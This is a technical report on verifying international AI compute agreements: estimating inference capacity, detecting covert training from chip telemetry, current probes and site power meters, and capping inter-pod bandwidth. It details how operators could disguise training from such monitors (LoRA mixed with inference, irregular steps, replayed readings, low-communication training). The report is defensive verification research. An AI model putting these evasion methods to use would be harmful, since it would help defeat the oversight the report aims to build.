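Longer prompts sharply reduce token output. In Epoch AI's model, the output of all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 falls from 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens to 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. The table applies the same reductions to the whole site. The average loads are assumptions.

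| Case | Prompt tokens per 1,000 generated | Average load | Generated tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 100% | 13 trillion |
| Middle | 25,000 | 75% | 3 trillion |
| Low | 128,000 | 50% | 170 billion |

The high case is about 80 times the low one, and prompt length accounts for a factor of 40. Much of that difference arises because the figures exclude prompt tokens. If they are included, the site at full load processes about 1.4 billion tokens per second with the short prompts and 500 million with the longest, a factor of less than three. An official who receives a tokens-per-day figure from an operator should ask whether it includes prompts.

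The low case probably understates what a well-run site could do for coding agents, because Epoch AI's model treats every request as new. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a performance test built from real sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, but most of the input repeats earlier steps. In a typical session, the server takes about 93 percent of the input from the KV cache. It then has to process only about 24 new input tokens for each output token, almost the same ratio as in the middle case. Reuse does not remove all the work of handling a long prompt, since the chips still have to fetch the stored cache from memory for each output token.

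### Simultaneous agents

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that measures how many agents a site could run, which token counts do not show directly. The test replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 steps, averaging about 27,000 input tokens per request, and adds agents until the system can no longer respond quickly enough.

Nvidia reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger successor to DeepSeek-V3, with a target speed of 30 tokens per second. Each GB300, the later and more capable Blackwell chip, supported 57.5 agents, while each H200 supported 1.4. Using these figures for the two generations at the example site gives:

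24,000 × 57.5 + 35,000 × 1.4 ≈ 1.43 million agents

The Blackwell chips would use half the site's power and run 97 percent of its agents, but they make up only 63 percent of its capacity as measured by rated arithmetic speed.

Memory explains part of the difference. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that H200s could serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a few users at a competitive cost but ran short of memory when serving many. The gap may be smaller than the test suggests, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200s and warns that the H200s may have more room for improvement. The GB200s in the example site also have less memory than GB300s, which would lower the total.

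A 100 MW site could run about 96,000 agents if all its power went to H200s, or about 2.6 million if it all went to GB300s. These are the low and high estimates when the site's chips are unknown.

Nvidia also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, but multiplying these figures by 100 would overstate the site's capacity by a factor of more than two. The test counts only the power that the chips and their memory draw, and leaves out other processors, networking and cooling. Based on Epoch AI's figures for complete servers, a megawatt of IT power supports about 26,000 agents on GB300s and just under 1,000 on H200s.

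Multiplying the number of agents by 30 tokens per second would overestimate the site's output, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools to run or for the chips to process new input.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how far apart the lowest and highest results would be.

| Input | Range | Effect on generated tokens | Effect on agents |
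|---|---|---|---|
| Power, estimated from cooling equipment | 67 to 167 MW | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Networking and other equipment | 0 to 35% on top of server power | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Chip generation | All Hopper to all Blackwell | 6 times | 27 times |
| Prompt length | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40 times | Fixed by the test |
| Average load | 50 to 100% | 2 times | Not relevant to the maximum |
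| Model | Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5.5 | About 4 times | About 4 times |

The range for the model is the roughest. OpenAI's price per generated token for GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times what Kimi K2.6's developer charges. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi K2.6 is sold at close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run per token.

Most of the error in estimates of generated tokens comes from uncertainty about prompt length, which can't be determined from images or electricity meters. The operator's records can show it, and knowing the type of business helps somewhat, since a chatbot usually has much shorter prompts than a coding agent. When estimating the number of agents, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the chip generation. An analyst who knows a site's power to within a factor of two or three would gain more by identifying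 the chips than by refining the power estimate.

A site's construction date helps show which chips it holds. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips only around the end of 2024, so a site that was full before then must have started with older ones. Import records and purchase contracts are better evidence, because an owner can replace the chips without constructing a new building. Nvidia reports that its next system, Vera Rubin, processes up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user receives 160 tokens per second. The gain may be much smaller at slower speeds, but even a fraction of it would make an estimate based on a site's original chips badly out of date.

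## Telling training from inference by measuring the chips

An official who has found an inference site and estimated its capacity still doesn't know whether its chips only run models or also train them. Physical measurements can help answer this without revealing the model or the users' text. They can detect chips that calculate gradients and update weights, but not every contribution to training, because generating rollouts is itself inference.

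### What gives training away

Training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it, because training includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer can move this energy use around but can't update the weights without it. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, so a chip that draws a lot of power may be training or may be reading a great many prompts. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them, and in 101 of these the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the same range as for training.

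Total energy is also a poor guide to the amount of computation. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could have done at its declared precision. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster, less precise format. With the strictest additional checks, including running the declared work again, the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to about 6 percent.

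The optimizer update is easier to recognise. The chip fetches the weights from memory but does little arithmetic on each one, so its power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update was the clearest sign of training on a single chip.

On a large cluster, gradient synchronisation adds a rhythm to the power draw. All the chips calculate together, then wait together while they exchange gradients. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham model this as a cycle of about one second, with power falling by around 30 percent during each exchange. Inference servers start and finish requests at different times, so a site that serves users normally has no such rhythm.

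### The instruments

| Instrument | What it reads | Who controls the reading | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings | Power, temperature, memory use and similar, about once a second | The operator, unless the hardware is tamper-proof | No measurable slowdown |
| Profiling software | Detailed activity inside the chip | The operator, unless the hardware is tamper-proof | Adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running time |
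| Current probe | Current in one chip's supply cables, thousands or millions of times a second | The verifier | A probe for each chip, and physical access |
| Rack or site power meter | Total power, at least twice a second | The verifier | Installing and guarding the meter |
| Timed puzzles | How quickly a chip answers | The verifier keeps the clock | Some of the chip's time, power or memory |

The example site has about 59,000 physical chips. Fitting a probe to each would be a large installation project, whereas a few meters could cover the whole site. Readings from built-in sensors are the cheapest to collect, but the verifier has to be able to trust them.

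### Built-in readings

Researchers were classifying work from chip readings well before governments took an interest. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published labelled data from 3,430 jobs on a cluster at MIT. Its best classifier used 60 seconds of readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job involved, with 93 percent accuracy. The same method was only 82 percent accurate on the first minute of each job, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network.

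All of those jobs were training runs, so the results don't show whether a classifier can tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that findings from such studies might not carry over to frontier models in commercial data centres. They suggested combining simple rules and trained classifiers with customers' declarations.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether chip measurements can distinguish training from inference. They recorded nine measurements every second with Nvidia's standard monitoring software: processor and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the chip's link to its host computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

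The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each 30-second window, it uses 166 statistics, including how regularly power rises and falls and how quickly memory fills up. It first checks whether the work is AI, then whether it is training. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator can't fool it just by running a chip at the levels typical of inference.

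The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall. It caught 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. It was at least 99.4 percent accurate on a chip model missing from its training data, although it had probably seen many of the same programs running on other chips.

These results are less informative about a busy inference site than they appear. The runs averaged under three minutes, and none used more than eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari also list serving many users at once as a gap in their data. The example site would spend most of its time doing this, so its false-positive rate could be quite different from 3 percent.

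### When the operator disguises training

An operator who is secretly training will try to make it look like permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of designing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. They tested 20 families of disguise, including changing how hard the chip works, using less memory, imitating other programs and mixing training with inference.

The original classifier missed one of the disguises completely. After training on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Neither result is strong evidence of whether it would catch a new disguise invented by an operator, so Rahman and Tajdari also left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that family.

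Mean accuracy in this test was 95.2 percent for disguises that an outsider could design. Including disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier lowered it to 92.2 percent. The classifier caught an average of 87 percent of one family of these insider disguises and 43 percent of the other, the lowest rate for any of the 20 families. This family used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Its updates are small, and the operator can surround them with ordinary inference.

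The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips. The nine readings don't include the fast links that carry most of this traffic, so the classifier must be detecting its effects on other readings. The result is encouraging because a large training run needs many chips, but the tests were on single servers. Rahman and Tajdari think training across many servers will probably remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but using more servers might allow disguises that are impossible on eight chips.

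### Why the readings need protection

How far a verifier can trust built-in readings depends on who is being monitored. A customer who rents chips can disguise a program but normally can't change what the cloud provider's monitoring software receives. A company that owns the site controls that software, so it could send the verifier invented readings, or replay readings recorded during earlier inference while the chips train a model. A better classifier would not detect this, because the readings it received would be false.

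Rahman and Tajdari identify three protections that would be needed against such an owner:

- The monitoring program must read the sensors through a path that the owner cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign each reading with its own key, in a way that prevents the owner from replaying old readings.
- The verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program or the classifier.

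Kimpson and colleagues write that such protected paths and trusted monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Until they do, built-in readings are much better suited to cloud providers checking their customers than to governments checking a company or another country.

An ordinary external power meter can partly check the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on a desktop computer and compared its readings with the chip's across 49 workloads. For undisguised work, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the plug. Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work much harder, which showed clearly at the plug but not in the chip's readings. An owner who falsified the chip's readings would therefore have to keep them consistent with a meter outside its control.

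### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the trust problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings at about 10 million samples per second. The 930 recordings covered 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

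Slower, cheaper equipment might work nearly as well. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 reduced accuracy only to about 95 percent.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings using four disguises. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training for three of the disguises, but LoRA mixed with inference was again the exception, at 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the brief power dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent.

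The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so the same amount of training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. LoRA also limits the operator, because it can adjust an existing model but is a poor way to train a new one.

The probe seems to do better against disguises than built-in readings do, but the two studies used different disguises and different hardware. The correct figure for comparison is the earlier study's mean accuracy of 92.2 percent on unseen disguises, including the insider disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp instead cite 98.2 percent, which is that study's overall accuracy.

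A bigger problem for inference sites is that Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained no token generation. The models only read text, in batches of the same size as in training. Generation, like the optimizer update, depends mostly on memory speed, so a server that alternates between reading prompts and generating answers might produce dips too. The added rule could misclassify these dips as training, and we can't tell from the recordings how often that would happen.

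### Recognising permitted work instead

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows, but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. Kimpson's equipment recorded at a different rate and with different filtering, which may explain some of the failures. But inspectors would face similar differences at every new site, and many sites have machines that only read prompts.

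Kimpson's alternative needs no examples of training. The operator declares everything the chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's current during that work. A program learns the pattern from these recordings and raises an alarm when the current deviates from it. To hide training, an operator then has to make it look like a particular declared job, which is harder than making it not look like training.

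In 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On the test day, it also found all 188 periods of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The disguises did not include LoRA mixed with inference, which was the hardest to detect in the other studies. The chip ran a single model with 168 million parameters, so its declared work was far simpler than a commercial site's.

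The method depends on the quality of the original recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor will usually raise alarms whenever the chip does it, so they will soon notice the mistake. It is much worse if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. The monitor can then miss later training while raising no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to work perfectly. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could still flag ordinary training while missing a disguised run.

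Inspectors therefore have to control what the chip does during the recording, and they have to record on several days. In a small additional test, a reference made from one session wrongly flagged 29 percent of token generation on other days.

### One meter for a whole site

Because a verifier may not get access to individual chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links get congested, so they adapted a sonar method for following a changing tone through background noise.

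The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Parshall (2026) reports in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that the pattern is detectable even further away, on the local electricity grid.

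Making the training steps extremely irregular was the only one of eight ways to hide the rhythm that worked well. The most effective version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring caught 87 percent of runs. In an experiment with a small model, training with this version needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the simulated inference has not been checked against a real site. The method relies on detecting a rhythm in power use, so it can miss training that lacks one and flag other work that has one. Machines that process prompts in large, regular batches might be flagged this way. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also hide the rhythm, and some sites may install them to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the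 chips.

### Timed tests on untrusted chips

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer it is in. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long the chip took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. Different puzzles load different parts of the chip, including the units that do most of the arithmetic for language models.

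Another test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable times, asks for a result the chip can calculate quickly only if the data is still there. When Monfared and colleagues moved the data to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

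These tests show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues used inference as the competing work. They don't report false-positive or false-negative rates, and they leave choosing thresholds to future work. Running puzzles continuously slows the chip's normal work and uses more power. The memory test has little effect on speed, but it fills three-quarters of an 80 GB H100's memory, leaving little room for a large model and its KV caches.

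Timed tests are therefore most useful for chips that an operator has declared idle. They might also help at a site that runs only small models. The memory test leaves 20 GB free, which is enough to run inference on a model with several billion parameters. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results, so the same space would hold only about 1.2 billion parameters. An operator could get around this limit by spreading training over more chips, but that would make the traffic between them easier to detect.

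### False alarms at a site that almost never trains

A false-positive rate of 3 percent sounds low, but its effect depends on how much training there is to find. Suppose that the example site uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and that a share *t* of its chips is training at any moment. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

0.989*t* / (0.989*t* + 0.0306(1 − *t*))

The table shows one 30-second check of all 59,000 chips.

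| Chips training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,900 (10%) | 5,835 | 1,625 | 78% |
| 590 (1%) | 584 | 1,787 | 25% |
| 59 (0.1%) | 58 | 1,804 | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97 percent of alarms were correct, because training made up about half of the windows. At a site where only one chip in a thousand is training, 97 percent of the same classifier's alarms would be false. With a check every 30 seconds, the classifier would raise about 5 million false alarms a day.

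Kimpson's method would also raise too many alarms for inspectors to follow up each one. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, which would mean about 6,700 an hour across the site. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm and the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time.

Requiring three alarms in a row from the same chip would remove most random false alarms but not systematic ones. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce the false alarms in each check from about 1,800 to two, while still catching 97 percent of the chips that were training. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a program that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next, as prompt reading did in Kimpson's test. Inspectors would have to investigate each such program once and then add it to a list of known exceptions.

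It also helps to check whether many chips trigger alarms together. The 59 chips in the last row of the table would need more than two years to perform the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's main training run, even at half their peak speed. A verifier concerned about large training runs could therefore ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of connected chips trigger them for hours. This would miss a small fine-tuning run, which matters if the agreement forbids all training.

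A site meter has an advantage here because it requires only one decision for the whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's day-long test has a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so a verifier who restarted it every day would expect a false alarm about once in three years at each site. In their simulations, the meter reliably detected training that used at least a fifth of the AI load, but the researchers did not test smaller shares. A verifier could use the meter to look for large runs and the chips' own readings to identify the machines involved.

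Even a correct alarm from Kimpson's method shows only that a chip did something its operator had not declared, which could be a maintenance job or a new product. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not establish a violation.

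## Restricting a cluster so that it can run models but not train them

Inspectors who measure chip activity can detect training only after it has begun. They could instead limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that large-scale training becomes too slow to be worth attempting. A well-chosen limit would barely slow inference, because copies of a model that serve users don't exchange gradients. Inspectors could also check the limit without seeing the model, its code or its users' text.

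A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists restrictions on the bandwidth and latency (speed and delay) of connections between chips as one way to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. If no available method gives enough assurance, the draft requires owners to switch their chips off.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

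Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set", meaning a pod of chips that its owner cannot easily network with others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, describes a design in which the manufacturer would assemble the pod and authorise each chip to connect only to the others in it. A root of trust, a protected component that verifies the rest of the hardware, would check for extra chips and altered firmware, and the chips would stop working if it found either.

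The same report describes a more flexible version, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It can exchange data with only a set number of chips, and only a regulator can change that number. Encrypting everything that leaves a chip could enforce the cap, because a chip without the right key could not read the data. The H100 already has encryption hardware for the link to its host computer, but the faster links between chips would probably need encryption hardware too.

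Both versions have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner of a fixed set must be able to replace one without being able to enlarge the pod. An owner also might need to tamper with only a few chips, which could collect the averaged gradients from one pod and pass them to the next.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes a way to restrict chips already in use. The owner installs network equipment with a physical switch between an ordinary fast connection of perhaps 400 gigabits per second and one of about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras confirm the switch's position. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some forms of training.

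Scher and Thiergart think this equipment could be ready in under two years. Its main weakness is that an owner can remove it as easily as install it. A government that left the agreement could quickly restore its fast connections, so the limit gives assurance only while inspectors still have access.

### The gap between training and serving

Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated the gap for DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes each, the gradients for its 671 billion parameters come to 1.34 TB. A server that holds one copy of the model has to send that much and receive as much again at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is:

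(1.34 TB + 1.34 TB) / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

To serve users, a server of 72 chips handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second on each chip. At two bytes per token, that comes to:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Rounded to 10^11 and 10^6, the two figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and then chose a limit. They assumed pods of 128 H100s, the number Meta used for each copy of the model during most of its training. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 GB per second. The same pod could process roughly 40,000 prompt tokens per second. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each token and the prompts would need only 85 kB per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as processing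 prompts.

They then assumed that the owner would use low-communication training to send 100 times less data, 100 times less often. That would reduce the training traffic to 13.1 MB per second, still about 150 times what the prompts need. They suggested a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kB per second) in each direction, which would slow even the low-communication run by a factor of about 100 while leaving inference some spare bandwidth.

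Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) is eight times higher than the limit of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), though the abbreviations are easy to confuse. The higher limit would slow the same low-communication training run by a factor of only 13.

Both limits are below the 1.4 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated for a busy 72-chip server. A real server would probably still stay within them, because 10,000 tokens per second is a high figure and tokens compress well, perhaps to less than one bit each. But faster chips or smaller models would increase traffic, so a verifier could not use the same limit for every pod. Separate limits for incoming and outgoing data would help, because models generate text more slowly than they read it. On the Llama figures, a pod would send only about 17 kB per second. A tight limit on outgoing data would barely affect serving,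 but it would restrict training, since each pod has to send gradients as well as receive them.

### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the method on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded its network traffic every 15 seconds.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB per second |
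| Low-communication training of the larger model | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Text inference | About 10 kB per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps between bursts |

A hard limit of 1 MB per second would have kept the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, and all three kinds of inference stayed below it. The results for images and video are useful because Scher and Thiergart had feared that an agreement might have to ban such output from restricted pods. Video was easier to keep under the limit than images, because each clip takes so much computation that the server sends data only occasionally. When generating images, two servers with two older chips each came within a third of the limit at one request every two seconds, so a large pod of current chips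 that produced only images would probably exceed it.

The low-communication run used DiLoCo, in which the two servers trained separately for 500 steps and then combined their results. This reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring software still detected the training easily, because each exchange produced a spike thousands of times higher than the traffic from text inference.

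An owner who wanted to hide the training run would send the updates at a steady rate instead of in bursts. At two bytes per weight, an update for an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB, which would take about four and a half hours to send at just under 1 MB per second. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would force the owner to spread the update over at least eight hours. The prototype was not tested against such a steady exchange. Without suspicious bursts to detect, the protection depends on how much the limit slows training.

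The test was also very small. Its models fitted on one or two chips, while a production model may run on dozens, with the work divided among them in several ways. The monitoring program did not cover every network port, and it ran on machines that the operator would control in practice. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version trivially spoofable. They point to a concurrent prototype by Amodo that puts the limit in separate network processors attached to each tray of chips, which is closer to what a verifier who distrusts the operator would need.

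The current software is best suited to a company that wants to make its claims more credible in its own country. Installing it would take a few weeks of engineering work, and it reveals only the amount of traffic. A treaty between rivals would need hardware that the owner cannot reprogram.

Loading a model also requires a faster connection than the limit allows. At 1 megabit per second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to reach a pod's memory. Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing fast connections about every 48 hours, but an owner could use that time to exchange gradients. One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's suggestions is safer. The owner first copies the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, and that server passes them to the pod after a check. If data can only flow inwards during loading, the pods cannot send out gradients during that time.

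### Training inside one pod

A limit on communication between pods does not prevent training within a pod. At half its peak 16-bit speed, a pod of 128 H100s could do the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about 20 months, although its memory would be slightly too small for the usual method. The example site has enough chips for about 460 such pods, and each could train a different small model or fine-tune a larger one.

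A cap on the number of chips in a pod would become weaker with each generation of hardware, because newer chips have more computing capacity. A rack of 72 GB200s, for example, has fewer chips than the H100 pod but more total capacity, and would need about 14 months to do the same arithmetic. A cap on the pod's total computing capacity would remain effective for longer.

Making the pods much smaller is not a good solution, because they also have to hold the models that users want. For example, eight H100s cannot run Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision. Scher and Thiergart note that an owner could deliberately use pods of four chips to show that a site does not run very large models.

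### How far low-communication training could erode the limit

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, works in four steps:

1. Every pod starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy on different data for a number of inner steps, often 100 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. The pods send each other the total change in their weights since the last exchange.
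4. Every pod applies the average of those changes, and the cycle starts again.

Owners can also compress what the pods send, by storing each number in fewer bits (quantisation) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification).

The table applies these methods to a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 steps. It counts only the time needed to move the data in each direction, because pods can calculate while they transfer.

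| How the pods exchange updates | Data per exchange | Exchanges | Total time at 1 megabyte per second | Total time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, in full | 1.34 TB | 235,000 | 10,000 years | 80,000 years |
| Every 100 steps, a quarter of the changes at 4 bits each | 84 GB | 2,350 | 6 years | 50 years |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 13.4 GB | 2,350 | 1 year | 8 years |
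| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 13.4 GB | 470 | 73 days | 1.6 years |

These times do not depend on how many chips the owner has. At the stricter limit, even the last method would take about as long as training on a single pod, so there would be little reason to connect pods. At the looser limit, it would take 73 days, which is practical for a training run.

The last two rows go well beyond what researchers have demonstrated. Scher and Thiergart cite one experiment in which 500 inner steps worked about as well as ordinary training, but the model had only 150 million parameters. In a follow-up with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 125 inner steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and 500 gave worse results still. The evidence for 100-fold compression comes from fine-tuning, not from training a new model. Scher and Thiergart expect the two savings to combine into a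 reduction of about 10,000-fold, as in the third row, but they present this as a rough estimate.

DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as the number of pods rises. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as one large cluster.

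An owner could avoid most of this loss by using only a few pods. Eight pods of 128 H100s could do the arithmetic of the DeepSeek-V3 run in about 75 days. With 50% more training to make up for the loss, the arithmetic and the transfers in the last row would each take a little under four months at 1 megabyte per second. The example site has enough Hopper chips for more than 270 such pods. If 500 inner steps and 100-fold compression ever work together on a large model, a limit of 1 megabyte per second will not be enough to prevent training.

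#### Runs over the internet

The best practical evidence comes from projects that train models over ordinary internet connections. To train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, contributors' machines ran 100 inner steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates at 8 bits per number. According to Epoch AI, the model performed about as well as another model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation, so the loss of quality was probably modest.

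Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the changes at 4 bits each would allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same connections. Larger models also need more data, so the run would take about 64 times as much computation, or roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's main run. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit such projects soon.

However, it does not expect training over the internet to catch up with the leading laboratories this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional runs. Their computation had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs, but volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips to sustain that growth.

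That obstacle does not protect a restricted inference site, because its owner already has the chips. The site's protection is that its connections are much slower than the internet's. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, which is 60 times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second and 7.5 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte per second. INTELLECT-1's seven-minute exchange would have taken almost three hours at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit and most of a day at Scher and Thiergart's. Successful training over the internet therefore suggests that the methods are heading toward working under these limits, but it does not show that they already do.

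Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without anyone in overall control. A laboratory that secretly linked its restricted pods would be doing distributed training. With good engineers and identical hardware, it could probably get more out of the same methods than a volunteer network can.

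Kryś and colleagues also worry about owners who split a training run between several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. A provider might notice regular exchanges of data with the same outside addresses, but the owner could obscure this pattern by delaying each exchange a few steps. A hard speed limit is more robust here than an alarm that looks for patterns, as long as every provider applies it. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training does not reduce the computation a model needs, so large owners keep their advantage and controls on the supply of chips still matter.

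#### Splitting the model instead of the data

Pods could also hold different layers of one very large model and pass intermediate results from one to the next, which is called pipeline parallelism. This avoids exchanging gradients for the whole model, but the pods must send thousands of numbers for each token, whereas the token's text takes only 17 bits.

Scher and Thiergart considered a chain of 128 pods. They assumed that each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, which is few for such a large model. At 125 kB per second, the chain could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the numbers 100-fold would raise this to 1,250, but Llama 3.1 405B was trained at 2.6 million tokens per second. Even at 1 MB per second with the same compression, the chain would need about 47 years to process DeepSeek-V3's training data.

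The assumption of 100-fold compression is plausible, since Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has achieved up to that much with an 8-billion-parameter model. But pipeline parallelism would need further savings of a similar size to threaten either limit.

#### Whether the limit can last

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term but finds their long-term value increasingly questionable. It cites DeepMind's success in training with 100 times less bandwidth and argues that a run is hard to detect if its owner splits it into small pieces. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think better methods will probably not completely close the gap between gradients and text, although the limits may have to change over time.

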